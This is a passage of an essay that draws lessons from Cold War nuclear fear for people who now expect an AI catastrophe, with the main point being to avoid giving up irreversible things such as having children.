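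Fear may also have helped to prevent nuclear war. In *War Begets War*, Lifton (2025) asks why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki. He says we don't know exactly, but that peace movements and the recognition of what happened in Hiroshima could have mattered more than deterrence. He was hardly neutral, having campaigned with the doctors' movement that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, and defenders of deterrence would credit the weapons. But if he is even partly right, the people who feared nuclear war helped to prevent it, which made their forecast look wrong and also protected those who ignored the danger.

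The people who gave up long-term plans still lost something by doing so. In the early 1980s, researchers interviewed 31 teenagers in the Boston area, and a few had decided not to have children because of the nuclear threat. Any who kept to that decision are now about 60 and could have had grown-up children. This doesn't prove they were foolish, since a reasonable choice can turn out badly. But they could not get the chance back, whereas people who had saved too little could save more later.

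Public fear was also a poor guide to the danger. Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes how Americans largely lost interest in nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1980, while the world's arsenals grew. Researchers lost interest too after the Cold War, and the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* reports almost no psychological research on the subject between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s. The weapons remained, and Kause and colleagues (2026) list reasons for renewed concern, including Russian threats to use them in the war on Ukraine and a Chinese build-up. People who now lie awake over AI may well find in five years that the dread has worn off, but that wouldn't be evidence that the problem has been solved.

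Nuclear history offers someone who expects AI catastrophe a lesson about making plans, but little reason to lower her p(doom). Leaders on both sides had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and knew that using it could destroy their own countries, whereas AI companies profit from each more capable model and have not seen a comparable disaster. Nuclear weapons also changed slowly enough that a year without nuclear war was some evidence about the next, but AI changes so fast that a 2026 without catastrophe is much weaker evidence about 2029. Still, unless she is nearly certain that catastrophe will come within a few years, she has the same reason as the Boston teenagers to be slow to give up anything she couldn't get back if she turned out to be wrong.
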